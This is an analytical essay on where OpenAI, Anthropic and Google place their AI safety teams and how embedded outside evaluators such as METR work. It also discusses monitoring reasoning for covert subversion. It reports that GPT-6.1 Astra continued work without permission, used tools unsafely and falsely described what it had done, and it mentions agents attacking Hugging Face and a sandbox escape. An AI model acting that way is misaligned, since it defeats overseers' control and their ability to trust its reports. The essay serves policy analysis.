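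An outside assessment that began in November gives an idea of what such a case might have to prove. OpenAI agreed to let four organisations examine its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, which it calls subversion. As Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports, it will assess four claims:

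- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model did plan it, its reasoning would reveal the plan.

These four pieces of evidence are not independent. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because the absence of observed subversion attempts is reassuring only if the monitors would have noticed one. Test results also depend on the fourth claim, because a model that recognises a test could behave well until the test is over. If a model's reasoning didn't reveal what it was planning, most of the case would therefore be weakened at once. This flaw is not purely hypothetical. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed, one of them a co-leader of its safety-case programme, mention that the reasoning of Astra-class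 models had become harder to monitor.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the September guidelines would be a huge improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but not enough for a sufficiently advanced system. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he recommends giving vetoes to the board and technical staff, not just to one level of management. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt to break a rule as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This is ordinary practice in the engineering that Byrnes admired. The shuttle's history shows why, since O-ring damage on many flights that landed safely was a warning sign.

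OpenAI's leaders later proposed extending the idea to the whole industry, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Every company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass an agreed level of capability. To pass the first level, a company would mainly have to show that it could still monitor its models. OpenAI left open who would enforce this.

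Such a rule needs a way to measure capability, and OpenAI favours perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Developers produce many of those gains through reinforcement learning, the stage of training for which OpenAI wants safety cases. A model could therefore become much more capable during that stage without crossing a threshold based on perplexity, and only the other tests would show that its developers needed to make a new safety case.

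## Where AI companies place their safety teams

OpenAI's guidelines for training runs give its head of safety a veto. A veto is less effective if its holder works for someone who wants the run to go ahead. Before the shuttle accidents, many of NASA's safety staff worked for managers who wanted to launch. A safety team's influence depends on who manages it, how many people and how much computing power it has, which models it can examine, and whether it can stop a release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have organized their safety teams differently, and OpenAI has reorganized its own several times since 2023.

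### OpenAI's separate teams

In July 2023, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by that July.

Alignment researchers need computing power because they test their methods by training models, and they compete with product teams for the same chips. OpenAI promised its alignment researchers 20 percent of the computing power it had in 2023, which was less generous than it sounded because the promise didn't cover what OpenAI would acquire later. If OpenAI had used 100 units of computing in the first year and doubled its use every year, it would have used 1,500 units over four years. A total of 20 units for alignment over that period would have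 been 1.3 percent.

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike said his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed, and he accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reports. OpenAI then dissolved the Superalignment team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. The team had prominent leaders and a public promise of support, but it relied on the rest of the company to keep that promise, much as safety staff at NASA's centres relied on the shuttle programme for money.

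Less than ten days later, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on all its projects. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member until that September, when OpenAI turned it into an independent committee of the board with the power to delay a launch.

OpenAI's directors already knew that formal power can be hard to use. In November 2023 they had dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Directors who tried to stop a release that most employees wanted might meet the same resistance, although the 2023 dispute wasn't about a model release.

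Meanwhile, people who worked on safety kept leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, told Fortune that, by his count, the number of people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by that August. He thought people had given up individually, and he didn't describe a plan to shrink the group.

OpenAI also closed two smaller teams. AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI, ended in 2024. Mission Alignment, which promoted OpenAI's stated aim of making AI benefit everyone, lasted from September 2024 until early 2026. Its seven employees moved to other teams, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. He had left the company by August 2026.

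Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps 'Spud' AI Model* that Altman gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams in March 2026 to concentrate on raising money, supply chains and data centres. The teams may have lost little practical help, since a chief executive busy raising money may not supervise closely, but they lost a manager who could settle their disputes with any other part of the company.

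The safety teams that OpenAI closed had different jobs, and none of them approved releases. Superalignment did research, and Mission Alignment mostly promoted a goal. Closing them could slow research or weaken the company's culture without removing a check on any particular model, so the closures don't necessarily show that OpenAI was steadily dismantling its safety work.

### The merger of safety and research

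In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. She reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced that he was leaving. Saachi Jain replaced him, at first temporarily, and reports to Glaese.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes a memo, obtained by Wired, in which Chen explained the change. He wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which gave it "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before." He told Wired that safety staff needed to be more closely involved in developing the most advanced models, and to influence decisions about models, products and launches earlier and more directly.

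Frequent releases are a good reason to involve safety staff more closely in development. A thorough three-week safety assessment would take up an eighth of a 24-week release cycle but half of a six-week one. When releases are that frequent, safety staff have to start while researchers are still training the model, and they need to hear about every later change. Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS fell behind later changes to the system.

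Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports critics' concern that safety staff inside a research organisation are less independent and have less leverage to block a launch. The newsletter writer aidatumpoint, in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, makes a similar complaint about the safety teams' reporting line, which now runs through Glaese to Chen.

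If Jain wanted to hold back a model and the researchers who trained it wanted to release it, Glaese could settle the matter herself because she is responsible for both groups, and Altman might never learn of the disagreement. Similarly, one official at NASA's Johnson Space Center led safety reviews for headquarters while advising the shuttle's programme manager. Glaese is an alignment researcher, so she probably understands the safety argument better than most executives would, but she is still under pressure to release models on time.

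A formal route around her exists for the most serious risks. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. NASA's engineers have a comparable right to take a disagreement up to the administrator. But the route depends on the people who use it, and one of them, Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the advisory group in 2025, left OpenAI that July. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists her among several departing safety leaders, along with Heidecke, Achiam and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar.

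Nancy Leveson recommends putting safety engineers inside design teams but having them report to someone outside the project with the standing to be heard. OpenAI's merger follows the first part of this advice, but whether it follows the second depends on what counts as outside the project. Glaese doesn't run a single model's development the way a programme manager runs a single aircraft's, but she and Chen are both responsible for producing better models.

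### Was the Preparedness team disbanded?

OpenAI's Preparedness team was responsible for assessing whether a model could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, and for designing ways to prevent it. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams. According to the report, which Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* summarises, OpenAI was streamlining the company before selling shares to the public.

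OpenAI denied a Financial Times report about its Preparedness team, but the newspaper did not withdraw the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The spokesperson said that strong research leaders were responsible for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improving AI, and that all of them reported to Jain.

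The two accounts agree more than the headlines suggest. Both describe separate people in charge of separate risks, and nobody seems to have lost a job. They disagree about whether those people still form a team. The disagreement may only be about wording, but it could also affect who considers the risks together. One specialist might accept that a model is good at breaking into computers, believing that it follows instructions, while another might accept that it sometimes exceeds its instructions, believing that it can't do much harm. If nobody puts the two findings together, OpenAI could approve a model that breaks into computers without permission.

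The shuttle programme had this problem when Boeing analysed its hazards one subsystem at a time. At OpenAI, the specialists all report to Jain, who could prevent it but also runs the company's other safety work. In July, OpenAI still had a head of Preparedness, hired earlier in the year, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. In August, the spokesperson said the specialists reported to Jain and didn't mention a head of Preparedness.

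### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

The merged organisation soon had to decide whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026 and use in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent. On 28 September, a day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Jain said Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done.

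GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued a project without asking for permission and tried to use external tools when that was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It also gave false accounts of what it had done. An accountant's assistant with these faults, told to prepare a payment for approval, might send it and then report that it was still awaiting approval.

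OpenAI wrote in its safety overview that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, was better than an earlier model at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. GPT-6 Astra's successor did somewhat worse in these respects, but it was less prone to what Jain called "model laziness", which is giving up when a task becomes hard. The two changes may well be connected, because a model that learns to keep going when it meets an obstacle may treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. Jain told reporters that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

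The new model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says the original report did not name them. Two worse results mean little without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. If it ran 20, and each had a one in ten chance of looking worse by luck, we would expect two worse results even from a model that was no less safe. Jain's description of specific misbehaviour makes luck an unlikely explanation, but outsiders can't check.

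It is also unclear exactly who found the problem. Mint credits OpenAI's safety team, while NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* says researchers flagged the behaviour. In a merged organisation, both could be true. Jain explained the decision publicly, but OpenAI hasn't made clear who made it. Jain may have refused to approve the release, Glaese or Chen may have decided after hearing from both sides, or Altman or the board may have stepped in. These possibilities imply very different things about how much power the safety team has.

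The decision is still evidence against the critics' worst fear, since OpenAI gave up a planned launch of a major model within three months of the merger, citing safety. But this decision was easier than others will be. OpenAI was under intense scrutiny because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and another model had escaped its sandbox on 20 September. It was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, so customers still had a strong model, much as the Navy could keep sailing its uncertified submarines under depth limits.

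Customers would also have noticed and disliked these faults. In Paul Christiano's terms, they were partly failures that make a product less useful, as when an assistant lies about its work, and companies have a commercial reason to fix such failures. A better test of the safety team's power would be a model that customers love and that fails only in some rare and dangerous way, just after a competitor has released something better.

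A model can also do harm without being released. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working inside OpenAI. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Jain said the company wanted development to be safe both internally and when it ships models to users. Jain also said that OpenAI holds models to a particularly high standard when it releases them to users, which suggests a lower one for internal use. OpenAI hasn't explained what it has since done with GPT-6.1 Astra.

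A safety team that must persuade others before anyone acts may be able to delay a launch but still be too slow to stop an accident. People usually have days or weeks to debate a release, but much less time to respond when a training run goes wrong. On 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes of the model's escape, according to Mint, but the company took about two and a half hours more to stop the run.

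### Anthropic's case for building what it studies

Several former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and many of its early staff worked on safety. The company doesn't separate safety research from developing advanced models, and it has argued since 2023 that doing so would make the research worse.

Anthropic argues that some safety methods can be tested only on large models. Researchers may want a model to criticise and correct its own answers, or to help people judge another model's work, but a small model does this too badly for anyone to learn whether the idea is sound. The prompt that Askell and colleagues tested at Anthropic, which improved only the larger programming models, is consistent with this. Anthropic also argues that some dangers, such as a model deceiving its supervisors, appear only in capable models, so researchers can't study them in weaker ones. Because capable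 models cost so much to train, a safety organisation that wants them needs income from selling products.

Anthropic says that researchers need capable systems to study safety, not that safety and capability are the same thing, as people say of bridges. Its critics can accept this and still dispute whether those researchers need to build the systems themselves. Hendrycks and Mazeika think that other people will build them anyway. A lot of useful work also doesn't need the largest models. Chen and colleagues' agents, for instance, found their repairs on small models, although nobody knows up to what model size such repairs keep working.

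The argument that safety researchers need to work at AI companies is harder to dismiss when they want to examine a particular system before its release. Studying a small model can't show whether Claude's next version hides its mistakes. Finding that out requires access to the new model, but a company could give that access to people it doesn't employ, and Anthropic has begun to do so.

Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer to make sure the company follows its own policy on dangerous capabilities. In October 2024 it gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Under the policy at the time, he and the chief executive decided together whether a model was safe enough to release. Employees could report breaches of the policy anonymously.

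Anthropic's arrangement looks rather like that of Naval Reactors, where the director is also the chief safety officer. The person in charge of safety has plenty of authority and knows the technology, so engineers are unlikely to ignore him, and he is unlikely to hear about changes late. But Naval Reactors is well protected from the fleet's demands, whereas Anthropic's officer works for a company that needs revenue from its next model, and the company can rewrite the policy he enforces.

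Anthropic has tried to make up for this through its board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, has the right to choose a majority of the directors. Those directors could replace a chief executive who ignored safety. This gives the trust a great deal of power in a crisis, at least on paper, but little influence over an ordinary release. Even in a crisis the directors might not prevail, since OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023 and he was back within days.

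### Google moves a team in the other direction

While OpenAI was bringing its safety staff closer to its researchers, Google was moving about 90 people who worked on responsibility out of its AI lab, DeepMind. News emerged in August 2026 that they would join Google's global affairs organisation early the next month. Their work includes assessing whether Gemini, Google's main AI model, creates chemical, biological or nuclear risks, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026).

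Google moved its AI safety team into global affairs, which handles public policy and relations with governments, as part of an overhaul of DeepMind. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that the move brought the team closer to the company's lobbyists, and that some people inside Google feared the team would become less independent and worse at finding risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that they also worried about losing access. Helen King, who has led responsibility work at DeepMind, gave assurances about the team's access, computing power and headcount.

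In 2024, Google moved its Responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind so that they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled" (*Building for our AI future*). Two years later, Chen gave a similar reason for OpenAI's merger.

The new arrangement looks more independent than OpenAI's on an organisation chart, because the people who assess Gemini no longer work for the people who build it. A research manager with a deadline can't cut their budget or hold back their promotions. But global affairs has interests of its own, because its staff have to persuade governments that Google's products are safe. Its managers would presumably dislike a scandal, which might make them more cautious than researchers about a risky release. They might also dislike a written record of a serious risk, particularly if a regulator could ask to see it.

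Safety staff who work far from the models can also get access too late, a problem the assurances about access were evidently meant to address. A risk assessor in any department can do good work with early access to each version of Gemini and enough computing power to test it properly, but can do little more than describe a nearly finished model received a week before launch. OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that an earlier ethics group, Responsible Innovation, also sat inside global affairs, and that in early 2024 it lost its leader and Google restructured it. A spokesperson said its work would continue in a stronger form.

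OpenAI's arrangement should keep safety staff better informed, and Google's should better protect them from research deadlines. Neither gives them a manager whose only responsibility is safety. The Navy does this through a separate safety and quality office, but it also has an independent technical authority with plenty of experienced engineers. AI companies, by contrast, compete for the few people who can do AI safety work.

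### Evaluators inside the company

Safety employees depend on their company for their pay wherever it places them. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed another approach, promising to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly endorsed the idea.

Anthropic carried out part of the promise on 15 October, when it announced that six employees of METR, the non-profit that had investigated the attack on Hugging Face, had moved into its offices. They have desks, company laptops and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

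Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* gives the fullest account of the terms on which six METR evaluators work inside Anthropic. METR can't see customers' data, confidential exchanges with lawyers or details of how the models are built, because its evaluators may also work with Anthropic's competitors. It can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require METR to black out passages, but only in narrow categories that the two agreed beforehand. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed. The six evaluators also can't share what they learn with other METR researchers who work with Anthropic.

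The right to complain about deletions is a clever provision because a company that hid an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret would avoid bad press about the finding but probably get bad press about the deletion.

METR has the best terms of any evaluator at Anthropic. The company sorts them into three tiers, which UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes, and METR is alone in the top one:

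| | Lowest tier | Middle tier | Top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, and others | Evaluators with wider assignments | METR |
| What they see | What they need for a narrow review | More information | Nearly what an employee sees |
| Can they publish? | Only with Anthropic's permission | Without its approval | Without its approval, apart from agreed deletions |

None of the announced terms lets an evaluator stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model, whereas any of three groups on the Navy's submarine programme can withhold approval. METR's power comes from publicity, which works best when the company expects to be embarrassed and has time to change its plans. Publicity is less effective if the report appears after the release. But not having a veto has some advantages, because nobody needs to lobby METR for approval and Anthropic can't defend a bad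 decision by saying that METR approved it.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect. One difference is that a bank can't ask its examiners to leave, and another is the number of people. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to miss whatever they don't have time to read.

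A simple calculation supports him. If six people can look closely at one project in 20, chosen at random, and three projects have a serious hidden problem, the chance that they find at least one of the three is about 14 percent. In practice, they would start with the projects that seemed most dangerous, especially those that worried employees had told them about. So a small team's success depends heavily on whether employees feel free to talk.

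In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report, quotes Balesni as saying former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks.

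Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals. A company has to protect information that a rival or a criminal could use, and an employee can break confidentiality rules with good intentions. Whoever is right, the dismissals would discourage other employees from speaking up. At Boeing, having to write up each conversation with the FAA seems to have discouraged people from talking to it, and the risk of losing a job would deter people much more. Clear rules about what employees may tell an evaluator, such as those Anthropic has announced for METR, would protect both the company's secrets and the people who speak up.

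### Who pays the evaluators?

Some of the evaluators depend on the companies they examine. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator before METR arrived, and said it would pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. They also run a joint business group, announced in December 2025.

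A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should not have other significant commercial business with the company it assesses. American law has had a similar rule for company auditors since 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting fraud. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other services. An auditor that earns both kinds of fees may lose both if it objects to the accounts.

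Anthropic has said that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture doesn't obviously meet that standard. A firm of its size could survive without Anthropic, but the managers responsible for the joint business might not want their colleagues to publish a damaging report. Anthropic also discussed trials with non-profits, which would use their own money. This removes the conflict of interest but limits how much the non-profits can do, because AI companies can easily offer evaluation staff higher salaries. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem "as always, is money", and that evaluators need a workable business model.

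AI companies could all pay into a common fund, with someone else choosing the evaluators. An evaluator then wouldn't lose its fee for criticising a company. Nuclear regulators in the United States already recover most of their costs from the companies they supervise, and those companies can't choose a more lenient inspector.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September that encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary and doesn't specify who pays the auditor, what the auditor can see or to whom the auditor reports. It also gives no auditor the power to block a release. The six companies could comply with arrangements as different as METR's six desks and a short visit by a firm that also sells their products.

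Auditors and evaluators also do different jobs. An auditor compares what a company did with a standard, such as a rule that two people must approve every release. An evaluator tries to find out what a model does. The Navy's auditors can achieve a lot because SUBSAFE has precise requirements for every weld and casting. AI companies mostly write their own standards, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company followed its policy even if the policy was too weak. Boeing, for example, followed many of its procedures on the 737 MAX, but the plane was still unsafe.

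Laws have only begun to fill these gaps. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required annual outside audits of companies that train the most advanced models. The state's 2025 law requires large developers to publish how they use outside assessors, but does not require them to hire any. The European Union's 2025 code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes further. It calls for independent outside evaluations of the riskiest general-purpose models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or its developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

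Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. German bridge engineers and public authorities divide their work in a similar way. Specialists examine the design, and an official who doesn't work for the builder can act on their findings. An evaluator in this system doesn't need a veto, but the Commission could use its power before a release only if it received the findings quickly and understood them.
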